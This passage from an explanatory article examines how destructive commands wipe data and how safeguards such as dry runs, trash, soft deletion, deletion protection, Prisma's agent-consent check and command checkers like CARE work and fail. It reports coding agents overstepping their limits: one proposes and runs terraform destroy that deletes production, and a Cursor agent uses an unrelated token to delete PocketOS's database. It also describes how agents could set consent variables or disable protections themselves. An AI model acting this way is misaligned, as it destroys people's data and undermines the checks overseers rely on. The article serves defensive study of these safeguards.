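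Grigorev told Claude to find the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, copied the archive to the new one and pointed Claude to it so that Claude could compare the old resources with the new. He didn't notice that Claude had unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the current one. When some duplicates proved hard to delete one by one, Claude proposed `terraform destroy` because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this was logical and let Claude run the command.

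His reasoning would have been right a little earlier:

| Moment | Contents of the state file | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| First run on the new laptop | nothing | nothing |
| After the interrupted `apply` | the duplicates | the duplicates |
| After Claude unpacked the archive | the production system | the production system |

The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the group of machines that ran the application. Test and production resources shared one state file, so the command deleted both. It would not have deleted any remaining duplicates, because the restored state file didn't list them.

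The missing state file caused the duplicates, but it also prevented Terraform from deleting production. Production became vulnerable only when the correct state file was restored, which is the usual remedy for a missing one. Fortune (2026) omits this decisive step and traces the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop" that confused the automation about what was safe to delete.

Both detailed accounts come from Grigorev, and neither includes the full session log. Still, the explanation fits what disappeared, because Terraform could not have deleted the production database using a state file that listed only the duplicates. Grigorev blames himself for approving the command and for mentioning the archive before checking that the clean-up was finished.

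At first he wasn't worried, because AWS made a backup every night at two. In the console he found a record of that night's backup, but the backup itself was gone. He had no support contract that covered technical problems, so he bought one, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS's staff replied in 40 minutes. They confirmed that the request had deleted the database and all its snapshots, but also found one that he couldn't see. They made it available to him the following night. The restored table of course answers had 1,943,200 rows.

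Afterwards, Grigorev moved the state file to S3, gave the new website its own Terraform project and turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform. A nightly job now restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it, because a backup can exist and still fail to restore.

### Backups that go with the database

Grigorev hadn't known that deleting a database on AWS also deletes its automated backups. He used the Relational Database Service (RDS), which runs databases for customers and backs them up automatically on a schedule. Customers can also request manual snapshots, which remain after the database is deleted.

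According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, a deletion request immediately removes the automated backups unless it asks to keep them. AWS also takes a final snapshot by default, but the request fails if it neither names the snapshot nor asks to skip it. Either change clears the error, but only naming the snapshot keeps the data.

| How someone deletes an RDS database | Automated backups | Final snapshot |
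|---|---|---|
| In the console | the user chooses | the user chooses |
| `aws rds delete-db-instance` | go, unless an option keeps them | the user must name it or skip it |
| `terraform destroy` | go, unless the configuration keeps them | the configuration must name it or skip it |
| By deleting a CloudFormation stack | go, unless the template keeps them | AWS takes one by default |

Since Grigorev's deletion went through and left no final snapshot, his configuration had probably skipped it.

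AWS's reply to a database deletion request can also mislead. In AWS's own example, the request skips the final snapshot and doesn't mention automated backups, so AWS deletes the automated backups. The reply still includes `BackupRetentionPeriod` with the value 7. This is a setting of the deleted database, but a reader could easily think it means AWS will keep the backups for seven days.

The console is safer because it shows both choices on the same screen and requires the user to type "delete me". AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says that deletion protection, which blocks a deletion until someone turns it off, is on by default for databases created in the console. Someone has to turn it on explicitly for a database that Terraform or an agent creates.

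AWS describes deleted backups as unrecoverable on one page, but says on another that recovery "might be possible for up to six days" if the customer contacts support at once. Grigorev's experience supports the second page, but recovery isn't guaranteed, and he couldn't have done it himself. Copies that AWS has already replicated to another region, a separate geographical area with its own data centres, remain.

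Other services have similar rules. Amazon's graph database, Neptune, deletes automated backups when the database is deleted but keeps manual snapshots, according to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance* page for Neptune. Azure SQL has traditionally kept a deleted database's backups with its logical server, an administrative container for several databases. A user could delete one database and restore it the next day, but deleting the server would remove the short-term backups of every database in it. Google's Cloud SQL long deleted backups along with the database, but later added a setting to keep them.

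### PocketOS and a single request

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which ran on the hosting service Railway. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in a post on X, later reposted as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He says the deletion took nine seconds.

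The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It found an access token, a long password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a request whose essential part was:

`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

The request identifies the storage volume only by a random code, so even a reader who knows what `volumeDelete` does has to look up the code to learn whether the volume belonged to a test system or to production.

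Press accounts differ on what the agent was trying to do. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the agent "went out of its way" to delete a vital database. Crane's post describes a less deliberate deletion. The agent was doing an unspecified "routine task" in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it met a login that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume. The agent later said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, though its own explanation is weak evidence. Railway agrees that nobody had asked the agent to delete a database.

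Crane and Railway disagree more about the token. Crane, who had created it to manage web addresses, calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project, or even one environment such as staging. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, the broadest scope available. A narrower token would have kept the agent out of production. But the limits Abdelwahab describes apply to where a token works. He mentions none on what it can do there, except for logins for outside applications. He also concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

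Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume on its website, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Crane quotes the chief executive's first reaction, that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", yet Railway's staff had explained this behaviour to another customer less than two weeks earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reports having two volumes attached to one database and deleting the wrong one on 13 April while trying to remove the spare with the same API request. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved.

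The backups disappeared from view along with the volume. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume. Railway's *Backups* lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among its caveats and describes the backups as copy-on-write, so a backup shares unchanged data with the original instead of duplicating it. That fits Crane's description but doesn't prove it. Abdelwahab describes a cascading deletion that made the backups "look unavailable" on the website, and says Railway also keeps separate copies at another site in case of a disaster.

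Early and later accounts differ on whether PocketOS got its data back. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that he had restored a three-month-old backup, that all later reservations were missing, and that Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover more. He and his customers were rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars. Techzine's report describes this stage, when months of data were not fully recoverable. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware writes "apparently in full". The later accounts are better evidence of the outcome, although nobody has published a check of the records, and Railway doesn't explain how it recovered them.

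Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. It also offers continuous archiving of PostgreSQL databases to a separate storage bucket.

### Stacks, resource groups and projects

Cloud providers let customers manage related resources together. A CloudFormation stack is the set of resources that one template created. In Azure, every resource belongs to a resource group, and in Google Cloud most belong to a project. One short command deletes a stack, resource group, or project along with its contents.

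| Command | What it deletes | Does it ask first? | What Ana can get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aws cloudformation delete-stack --stack-name ana-shop` | the stack's resources, except those the template keeps | no | databases in RDS, from a snapshot; little else by default |
| `az group delete --name ana-shop` | everything in the resource group | yes, unless `--yes` | not the group, though some services keep deleted items for a time |
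| `gcloud projects delete ana-shop` | everything in the project | yes, unless `--quiet` | the project, for 30 days, but perhaps not its stored files |

The Azure and Google Cloud entries describe long-standing defaults. Google Cloud shuts a project down immediately and permanently deletes it after 30 days, but some services, including file storage, may delete their data much sooner.

A CloudFormation stack contains only resources that CloudFormation created or that somebody deliberately added to it, but an Azure resource group has no such limit. If Ana's colleague Ben puts a reporting database in a group called `ana-test`, Ana's `az group delete` deletes it when she has finished her tests, even if she has never heard of it. By default, Terraform's Azure provider refuses to delete a resource group that still contains resources missing from the state file, but `az group delete` has no equivalent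 check.

By default, CloudFormation takes a snapshot of a standalone RDS database instance before deleting it, but it deletes an EBS volume without a snapshot unless the template requests one. It also deletes Secrets Manager secrets without their normal recovery period.

Deleting a CloudFormation stack fails if its S3 bucket still contains files, and CloudFormation may have already deleted other resources in the stack. The obvious way to finish is to empty the bucket with `aws s3 rm s3://ana-shop --recursive`. Unless the bucket keeps old versions, this clears the error but permanently deletes Ana's files.

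### A blank field and a year's delay

In May 2024, UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with over 647,000 members, lost much of its computing system because somebody had left out a value more than a year earlier. Members couldn't see their balances for a few weeks, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra*.

UniSuper rented a private cloud, a large group of virtual machines, from Google. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google staff set it up in early 2023 with an internal tool and left one parameter blank. The tool then applied a default that nobody involved knew about, a fixed one-year term followed by automatic deletion. When the term ended, Google's system deleted the private cloud.

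Google normally notifies customers before a deletion they have requested. UniSuper had not requested this one, so it received no warning. Nobody typed a destructive command on the day of the deletion. To catch the problem in the original command, a reviewer would have had to notice that a value was missing and know what the tool would use instead.

In the first public statement, UniSuper (2024) and Google jointly said that the fund had duplicate systems in "two geographies" and that the deletion removed both. Google's later report describes one private cloud across two zones of a single region, and UniSuper's page now refers readers to that report for clarification. Zones are separate sites within a region, so the arrangement protected the fund against a fire or power failure at one site, but not against deletion of the private cloud that contained both copies.

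UniSuper had backups with another provider and in Google's ordinary file storage. The Google backups were in the same region as the deleted machines, but they survived because they weren't part of the private cloud. Google and UniSuper used them to restore the fund's systems over several days.

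## Dry runs, trash, soft deletion and other safeguards in the commands

UniSuper's backups survived the deletion, but restoring from them took days. Besides the shell-variable checks and no-overwrite options described earlier, many commands have built-in safeguards that take less time than restoring from backups. Some commands preview a deletion, some keep deleted data for a while, and some stop unless the user meets a condition.

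### Previewing a deletion

When Ana mirrored her backup onto her laptop by mistake, rsync deleted 50 new documents. If she had added `-nv` to the command, rsync would have printed 50 lines beginning with "deleting" and changed nothing. The `-n` option requests a dry run, and `-v` makes rsync list the files. The rsync manual recommends a dry run before any use of `--delete`. It also says that the itemized list that `-i` prints should be identical in the dry run and the real run, and that any difference not caused by a system failure is a bug.

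An rsync dry run without `-v` or `-i` prints nothing, whether the real command would delete 50 files or none. Users can also mistake a dry run for a finished backup. Korb (2020) points out in *Question/comment about -n (dry run) flag of rsync* that rsync with `-v` prints "(DRY RUN)" at the end of its last line, so anyone who looks only at the start of a long list will miss it.

A preview is reliable only if it uses the same options as the real command. `git clean -n` lists untracked files but leaves out the untracked folders and ignored files that `git clean -fdx` would delete. The matching preview is `git clean -ndx`. `git clean -i` shows the list and lets the user choose what to delete.

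The letter `n` has other meanings elsewhere. `kubectl -n` selects a namespace, and `git commit -n` skips the checks that a project runs before each commit. `rm` has no dry run, but Ana can make one by putting another command in front:

`printf '%s\n' rm -rf "$dir"/*`

The shell expands the line as usual, and `printf` prints each resulting argument on its own line. If `dir` is empty, the output includes `/bin`, `/boot` and the rest of the root directory. Previewing a command this way doesn't work with redirection. `echo sort names.txt > list.txt` still overwrites `list.txt`, because the shell carries out the `>` itself.

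### When the preview is out of date

A dry run only shows what a command would do if it ran at that moment. If Ana tests her mirror job in the afternoon and the external disk comes loose in the evening, the job will still empty the backup at two in the morning.

Terraform has the same problem on a larger scale, since several people may change the same system. Suppose Ana runs `terraform plan` on Monday and sees one new server. On Tuesday Ben marks the database for replacement with `terraform taint`. On Wednesday Ana runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`. According to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, `apply` makes a new plan unless the user supplies a saved one, so Ana's command replaces the database without prompting her. HashiCorp recommends `-auto-approve` only where nobody can change the infrastructure outside the Terraform workflow, but following that advice would not have prevented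 this, because Ben's command was part of the workflow.

Saving the plan avoids this:

```
terraform plan -out=shop.tfplan
terraform apply shop.tfplan
```

HashiCorp explains that the second command performs only the changes listed in the file. If the state file has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan, according to Educative's training page *Generate and Review Execution Plan for Terraform*. Ben's mark is in the state file, so Terraform would have rejected Monday's plan.

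Terraform doesn't ask for approval when it applies a saved plan, because supplying the file counts as approval, according to HashiCorp's *Command*, an older reference page. Somebody therefore has to read the plan before it is applied. Terraform also checks only the state file when deciding whether to reject a saved plan. If the plan replaces an empty test database and Ben loads 5,000 orders into it before Ana applies the plan, the state file stays the same and Terraform deletes the orders.

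### Effects that come after the preview stops

Kubernetes' `kubectl` has two kinds of dry run. With `--dry-run=client`, it only prints the object it would send. With `--dry-run=server`, it sends the request, and the cluster runs its usual checks but stores nothing. The design document, *KEP-576* (2018), kept the weaker client mode as the default for a plain `--dry-run` so that existing scripts would keep working.

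Kubernetes guarantees that a server dry run has no side effects. Some clusters run extra programs, called admission controllers, that check or alter each request. If one would cause a side effect during a dry run, the request fails.

A dry run of `kubectl delete namespace shop-test` reports only the namespace, not its contents. The controllers that remove the contents start only after Kubernetes has stored a deletion time on the namespace, which a dry run never does.

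A login that can preview a deletion in Kubernetes can also perform it, because both need the same permission. But `terraform plan` usually works with a login that can only read the cloud account, so a team can let an agent prepare plans without giving it the login that applies them.

Prisma 8 labels each operation in its plans. According to Madden, the labels are "additive", "widening", "data" and "destructive", and other programs can read them. A release script could therefore stop at every destructive change, but the label doesn't show whether a dropped column contains any data.

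### Trash

Files that Ana deletes in her desktop's file manager go to a trash folder. Linux desktops follow a shared specification by Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014), which distinguishes trashing a file from erasing it. When Ana trashes `/home/ana/plan.txt`, the file manager does two things:

1. It creates a small file, `plan.txt.trashinfo`, that records the original path and the time. If that name is taken, it picks another.
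2. It moves `plan.txt` into the trash folder under the matching name.

To restore a file from the trash, the file manager reads the recorded path and moves the file back. `rm` erases a file by removing its name from the file system, which frees the space. The trash is only a convention that programs follow, and the operating system doesn't enforce it. `git clean`, `rsync --delete` and most scripts bypass it, as `rm` does. Command-line tools such as `trash-put` move files to the trash, but the user has to call them. An alias that replaces `rm` with a trash tool fails in the same places as an alias for `mv -i`.

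Moving a file to a trash folder on another disk means copying it, which can be slow. The specification also allows a program to use a trash folder on each disk or to refuse to trash the file. A program that refuses must tell the user and must not erase the file without confirmation. Enlightenment's *Efreet_Trash* documents an option called `force_delete` that permanently deletes files on other file systems without asking, so a program that uses it would have to ask the user first.

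Moving a file to the trash also doesn't free any disk space. If Ana asks an agent to make room on a full disk and the agent trashes 40 gigabytes of old downloads, the disk is still full. The natural next step is to empty the trash, which erases everything else in it too. Ramendik and colleagues mention anecdotal reports of people who kept important documents in the trash and lost them when it was emptied.

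The trash folder is normally inside the home directory, so `rm -rf ~/` deletes it along with everything else. A trash tool given `~/` would probably stop with an error, because a folder can't be moved into one of its own subfolders. `rm` avoids this error because it deletes the contents one by one.

### Soft deletion and old versions

Soft deletion applies the idea of the trash to databases and online services. In its simplest form, a programmer adds a column called `deleted_at` to the customers table. Deleting customer 7 then becomes an update:

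`UPDATE customers SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 7;`

The shop's program shows only customers whose `deleted_at` is empty. Setting that column removes no row, so it starts no cascade, and clearing it brings the customer back. If somebody forgets the `WHERE` clause in the update that sets `deleted_at`, every customer vanishes from the shop. The rows are still there, but the update has overwritten the dates on which earlier customers left. The scheme works only for programs that follow it, so an agent that connects to the database and runs `DELETE FROM customers` deletes the rows for good.

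Amazon's S3 storage has a version of this called versioning, which the owner of a bucket has to turn on. It covers overwriting as well as deletion, unlike a trash folder. Here Ana uploads a logo, replaces it and then deletes it:

| Step | What the bucket stores | What `aws s3 ls` shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ana uploads `logo.png` | version 1 | `logo.png` |
| She uploads a new logo under the same name | versions 1 and 2 | `logo.png` |
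| She runs `aws s3 rm` on it | versions 1 and 2, and a delete marker | nothing |
| She removes the delete marker | versions 1 and 2 | `logo.png`, as before |
| She deletes version 2 by its identifier | version 1 | `logo.png`, with the old picture |

A delete marker is an empty entry that hides the older versions, but a request that names a version permanently deletes that version.

Keeping every version costs money, so owners usually add a rule that deletes old versions after, say, 30 days. Ana then has that long to notice a loss. Some settings remove the protection. Terraform normally can't delete a bucket that contains files, but with `force_destroy = true` it deletes every version of every file and then the bucket.

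Soft deletion can also cause an error that tempts people to bypass it. AWS Secrets Manager, which stores passwords, keeps a deleted secret for 7 to 30 days and blocks new secrets with the same name during that period. Someone who deletes a test system and recreates it within that period therefore gets an error. Deleting the secret with `--force-delete-without-recovery` avoids the wait, but an agent that learned this on the test system could use the same option in production.

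Soft deletion may also cover only some ways of deleting a thing, as the PocketOS loss on Railway showed.

### Force pushes with a condition

`git push --force-with-lease` replaces the remote branch only if it still points to the commit stored in a local record called `origin/main`. `git fetch` updates that record.

Suppose Ben has pushed a commit, B, and wants to replace it with a corrected version, B2. Meanwhile Ana builds a commit, A, on top of B.

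| Step | `main` on the remote | Ben's record, `origin/main` | Ben's own `main` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben pushes B | B | B | B |
| Ben corrects B on his machine | B | B | B2 |
| Ana pushes A | A | B | B2 |
| Ben's editor runs `git fetch` in the background | A | A | B2 |
| Ben runs `git push --force-with-lease` | B2 | B2 | B2 |

Without the background fetch, the record would still have pointed to B, and git would have refused the push. The fetch moved the record to A, so git accepted the push, which removed Ana's commit from the shared branch before Ben had seen it. Git's manual warns that anything that fetches in the background "trivially" defeats the protection. The blog post *Git* (2023) explains that this happens because people can fetch a commit without looking at it. The fetch also downloaded A, so Ben can still find it in the reflog of `origin/main`.

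A coding agent can make this mistake without a background process. If git refuses the agent's push, an obvious next step is to run `git fetch` and repeat the push, which then succeeds.

Adding `--force-if-includes` closes this gap. Git then searches the reflog of Ben's `main` for an entry that is A or has A in its history. Ben's reflog has only B2, B and earlier commits, so git refuses the push. If he had run `git pull` and combined A with his own work, the reflog would have such an entry. Git's *push*, the message accompanying this change, gives the aim as catching updates that arrived after the user last brought the branch up to date.

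The check establishes only that Ben's branch once included A, not that the new version does. If Ben ran `git reset --hard origin/main`, changed his mind and reset the branch to B2, the reflog would still contain A, so the check would pass and the push would delete A.

According to the manual, `--force-if-includes` has no effect without `--force-with-lease`, or when the user states the expected commit, as in `--force-with-lease=main:4f1c2aa`. That form is still safe because, if `4f1c2aa` is B, the push fails whenever the remote has moved on from B, however many fetches have happened since. Adding `--force` to any of these commands turns off all the checks.

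### Confirmation prompts

A confirmation prompt gives the user a last chance to stop. Most tools that prompt let the user skip this step with an option such as `-f`, `-y` or Terraform's `-auto-approve`. For tools without such an option, the user can pipe in the output of `yes`, a standard program that prints `y` endlessly.

When an agent runs a command that asks for confirmation and nobody is there to answer, the command fails or hangs. Adding an option such as `-y`, which approves the prompt in advance, fixes both problems and usually does no harm. For example, `apt-get install -y` is a routine way to install software on many Linux systems. But in Prisma 8's `db update -y`, the same option approves dropping a database column. Some error messages even name the option to add, as those of older Prisma commands did.

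People also stop reading prompts that keep appearing without consequence. Psychologists call this weakening response habituation. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with later showings. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention longer.

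Prompts still have some use. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings in two web browsers. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's encryption certificate, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. One explanation the researchers considered was that Chrome users saw the certificate warning more often, because Firefox could remember an exception. These studies concern browsers, and approving an agent's commands may work differently. But users would be expected to habituate to an agent that asks before every harmless `ls`.

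Some prompts make the user type a confirmation, though an agent can type it too. AWS's console asks for "delete me" for every database, so typing it can become a habit. GitHub asks for the name of the repository, which forces the user to look at what is about to be deleted.

### Prisma's consent requirement

Prisma's tools for version 7 and earlier have a prompt designed for agents. Prisma (2025) introduced it in version 6.15.0 on 27 August 2025, about a month after the Replit loss. The command-line program checks its environment for signs of an agent, and the announcement lists Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit.

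Prisma's *reset*, a reference page, describes what happens when one of them runs `prisma migrate reset --force`:

1. Prisma blocks the command and prints an error message.
2. The agent explains to the user what it is trying to do and warns that this will destroy all data.
3. The agent confirms whether the database is for development or production, and asks for explicit consent.
4. If the user agrees, the agent sets a variable named `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION` and runs the command again.

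This improves on an error that recommends `--force`, because an agent that follows the message will ask a person first. It also raises the question of which database the command will reach, which decided the outcome in the Supabase and `.env` accidents. But Prisma enforces only the first step. The agent sets the variable itself, and Prisma can't check that anybody agreed, so an agent that set it without asking would get the same result.

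The user also depends on the agent's description of the database. If the agent wrongly describes the database at `DATABASE_URL` as a test database, the user may reasonably agree to wipe it. Agents that Prisma doesn't detect avoid the check. Prisma may also fail to detect an agent it normally recognises if the agent's harness runs commands in a separate environment without the usual signs of an agent.

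The reference page describes the check only for `migrate reset`, whereas the Supabase loss came from `prisma migrate diff`.

### Deletion protection

The deletion protection that Grigorev turned on in AWS is a setting of the database itself. Terraform has a rule of its own, `prevent_destroy`, which goes inside the resource's block:

```
resource "aws_db_instance" "shop" {
  identifier = "shop-production"
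  lifecycle {
    prevent_destroy = true
  }
}
```

According to HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference*, if a database's resource block sets `prevent_destroy` to true, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy the database. But Terraform reads this rule from the configuration and doesn't copy it to the state file. If someone removes the whole resource block, they also remove the rule, and Terraform deletes the database.

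The table compares the two kinds of protection, each used alone.

| Action | With `prevent_destroy` | With AWS's deletion protection |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on encryption, which requires a replacement | database stays | database stays |
| `terraform destroy` | database stays | database stays, but other resources may go |
| Remove the database's block and apply | database deleted | database stays |
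| Rename the block without a `moved` block and apply | database deleted | database stays |
| `aws rds delete-db-instance` | database deleted | database stays |
| `DROP TABLE orders` | orders deleted | orders deleted |

The renamed block is the easiest to overlook because the file contains `prevent_destroy = true` before and after the edit. The rule now applies to the new name, but the state file still lists the real database under the old one.

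People often remove a block when they want Terraform to stop managing something without deleting it. Replacing it with a `removed` block that sets `destroy = false` has that effect. HashiCorp's *Request for testing* presented this in late 2023 as safer than `terraform state rm`, which edits the state file directly, because the change appears in the plan first.

HashiCorp advises using `prevent_destroy` sparingly because it also blocks legitimate replacements. When nurhun asked in *Prevent_destroy with apply* how to protect a resource "by any means", a respondent said that only a system outside Terraform could do that, such as an option in the service itself.

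AWS's setting meets that description, but anyone whose login can change the database's settings can turn it off. The error message for a refused deletion even includes instructions to disable the protection and try again. An agent with an administrator's login can do that in one extra command, so the protection is much stronger if the agent's login can't change the setting. Neither kind of protection covers the rows, so an agent can still drop every table and leave the protected database running but empty.

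### The safeguards side by side

| Convention | When it acts | What it needs to know | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | before the command | the options and state of the real run | a change in between; effects that start later |
| Saved Terraform plan | between planning and applying | whether the state file has changed | nobody reading the plan; new data in a listed resource |
| Trash | at deletion | the file's original path | `rm` and other direct deletion; emptying the trash |
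| Soft deletion and versioning | at deletion; with versioning, also at overwriting | how long to keep the data | a permanent purge; noticing too late; an unprotected route |
| `--force-with-lease` | at the push | where the remote branch was at the last fetch | a fetch that nobody looks at; `--force` |
| `--force-if-includes` | at the push | what the local branch has contained | use without a lease; taking in a commit and then dropping it |
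| Confirmation prompt | just before the command acts | whether the user really agrees | `-f`, `-y`, `-auto-approve`; habituation |
| Prisma's consent requirement | when an agent runs a reset | whether an agent is running the command, and whether a person agreed | an unrecognised agent; an agent that sets the variable unasked |
| `prevent_destroy` | when Terraform plans | the rule in the resource's current block | removing or renaming the block; any other tool |
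| Deletion protection in the service | when the service receives the request | the resource's setting | a login that can turn it off; deleting the contents instead |

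## Whether a command's danger can be judged before it runs

Most of the safeguards described so far are each specific to one tool. A coding agent's harness can instead check every command before the shell receives it, then run it, block it or prompt the user. The harness has to distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones to make that choice.

### The same text in two folders

The command `rm -rf build/*` can delete replaceable web pages in one folder and family photographs in another. A checker that receives only the command's text has to give the same answer in both cases, so it either blocks a routine cleanup or allows the photographs to be deleted. More rules or a better model can't fix this, because the text is identical in both cases.

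*Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) precisely defines what a shell command does, given the command and the state of the operating system. Its program can run a command on the real system or on a simulated one. A checker could use such a simulation, but the result would be only as accurate as the simulation's copy of the files and variables.

Some commands can be judged from their text alone. `mkfs`, which creates a new file system on a disk, is dangerous almost anywhere, while `ls` is almost always harmless. The danger of `rm`, `mv`, `git reset --hard` and `terraform destroy` depends more on where they run.

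### What each kind of checker works from

| Kind of check | What it works from | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern list | the characters of the command | the command's structure and the machine's state |
| Parser | programs, arguments and redirections | the values of variables; which files exist |
| Symbolic analysis | a script and the states it might run in | which of those states is the real one |
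| Model judge | the text, and often the user's request | anything that nobody has typed or printed |
| Check after expansion | the final arguments | what the files are worth; targets that the program picks itself |

Most coding agents come with a list of patterns for filtering commands. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, counted 120 default rules in Codex, 122 in GitHub Copilot and 10 in OpenCode. They also collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter judged a command by its wording and missed its effect. People chose to publish these reports, so they don't show how often filters fail.

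A parser divides the command into its parts, as the shell does. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a harness can't use the same parser both to approve commands and to refuse them. Running a command without asking requires a reading that matches the shell's exactly, while refusing one requires a broad reading that picks up anything possibly dangerous. The paper proposes using both readings and asking the user about whatever the strict one can't fully account for, though this means more questions about odd but harmless commands. Even a perfect parser works on the text before the shell expands it, and the Mythic Society's command looked limited to one cache folder until the shell expanded it.

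Symbolic analysis examines what a script could do in different circumstances. *Caruca* (2025) contrasts ShellCheck, which checks a script's syntax, with the research tool Shseer, which analyzes the script's possible effects on files to find cases where it might delete a system directory. This approach suits mistakes like Steam's, where the deletion was safe unless an earlier change of directory had failed. It can identify a dangerous case, but it doesn't determine whether a particular run will be one.

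A model judge can also consider what the user asked for. On its engineering blog, Anthropic lists incidents from its own work, including one in which a model misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches. A rule about `git push` could not have determined whether that deletion was acceptable, because the same deletion would have been correct if somebody had requested it. Another incident was an attempt to run migrations against a production database. A judge might miss that danger if the database's address were in an `.env` file that nobody had opened during the conversation.

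A check on `rm` that ran after the shell expanded the command would receive the actual paths. A rule against deleting any home directory, or any directory at the top of the file system, would have stopped the Steam and Mythic Society deletions and the `~/` command of December 2025. It would also have stopped the Codex losses, if the reconstruction of them is right.

A checker can't always expand a command without running part of it. In `rm -rf "$(./list-old-builds)"`, the checker would have to run the script to learn what `rm` will receive, and the script may have side effects. Expanding `git reset --hard` or `docker volume prune -af` also reveals nothing, because they contain no variables or wildcards. Git and Docker determine what to delete after they start, so a checker would have to query each separately.

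### CARE and its 549 commands

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that combines several of these methods. The checker receives one command at a time, along with the locations of the project and the user's home directory, and can follow symbolic links. It doesn't receive the conversation or the user's request.

CARE gives each command four scores between 0 and 1. They cover the kind of program, the sensitivity of the paths, matches with 139 known dangerous patterns, and risky structure such as piping a download into a shell. It then combines them:

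`total = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure`

CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15 and blocks one at 0.35 or above. Between those values, it blocks the command if one part of the evidence is strong enough, and otherwise uses a language model to decide.

The command `mv draft.txt thesis.txt` destroys any existing `thesis.txt`. CARE's program score for `mv` is 0.15, and its path score for files in the project is zero. If no pattern matches, the total is 0.045 and CARE allows the command. Ana's two `build` folders would also both have a path score of zero if she were working in the folder that contained them. Path information helps CARE tell a project from a system directory, but it doesn't help CARE tell web pages from photographs.

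The test set had 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. Most of the dangerous commands came from collections of simulated attacks, and most of the safe ones came from a public set of commands written for everyday tasks. Liu and colleagues compared CARE with rule-based checkers and six set-ups that used a model. Three used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a general coding model, and the other three used safety models from IBM, Meta and OpenAI.

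For 26 commands that Liu and colleagues classed as destructive, they published results for some of the checkers:

| Checker | Destructive commands caught | Safe commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 22 text patterns | 50.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder as a judge | 84.6% | 11.25% |
| Granite Guardian, IBM's safety model | 92.3% | 45.90% |
| CARE | 88.5% | 0.91% |

The last three differ by only one or two catches out of 26 commands, so the ranking by detection means little. The difference in false alarms is much more reliable, since CARE flagged 3 of the 329 safe commands, Qwen3-Coder flagged 37, and Granite Guardian flagged 151. CARE caught 75.9% of all 220 dangerous commands.

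Qwen3-Coder saw only the command and had to judge it in one word. It is also a small model by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how well a stronger judge would do with the whole conversation. But using the same model to write and judge commands may be a mistake. In another test, Qwen3-Coder wrote 600 commands in response to harmful requests. With CARE's judge turned off, 37.3% of them got through and succeeded. With Qwen3-Coder as the judge, 52.5% did.

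Each command in the test set has a single label, even though its safety can depend on run-time state. For example, one command labeled "safe" copies a build folder to another machine with `rsync -avz`, which can overwrite newer files if that machine has any. The labels are based only on the command's text, so the test can't measure how often a checker goes wrong because of run-time state. Liu and colleagues also leave out dangers that build up over several commands, such as a variable changed in an earlier step.

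### Invalid commands and destructive ones

Besides the code-edit experiment described earlier, Althoubi tested whether a program can detect invalid commands before they run. The test used 9,930 commands for 482 tools. A fifth were valid examples from the tldr guides. The rest were split equally among four kinds of artificial error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option such as `--colr`, and an invalid short option.

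The checker ran Bash's own syntax test, looked for the program on the machine, and compared the command's options with those in the program's help text. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. All 198 false alarms involved real options that it had failed to find in the help text. The syntax and program checks produced no false alarms and caught half of the errors, a share set by the design because they cover exactly two of the four groups.

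An invalid command is usually harmless, because the program prints an error and stops. One exception is the misspelled `srot names.txt > list.txt`, which still empties `list.txt`, a loss Althoubi's checker would have prevented. But `rm -rf "$dir"/*`, `git clean -fdx` and `terraform destroy` are valid, like nearly all the commands in the incidents described so far, so they would pass every check. Althoubi acknowledges that the method cannot detect valid commands with harmful effects, so the 95.8% is not a detection rate for dangerous commands.

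The errors were synthetic and the tests ran on one Linux machine. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all of them were valid. This small sample suggests that invalid commands may be a minor part of what agents get wrong.

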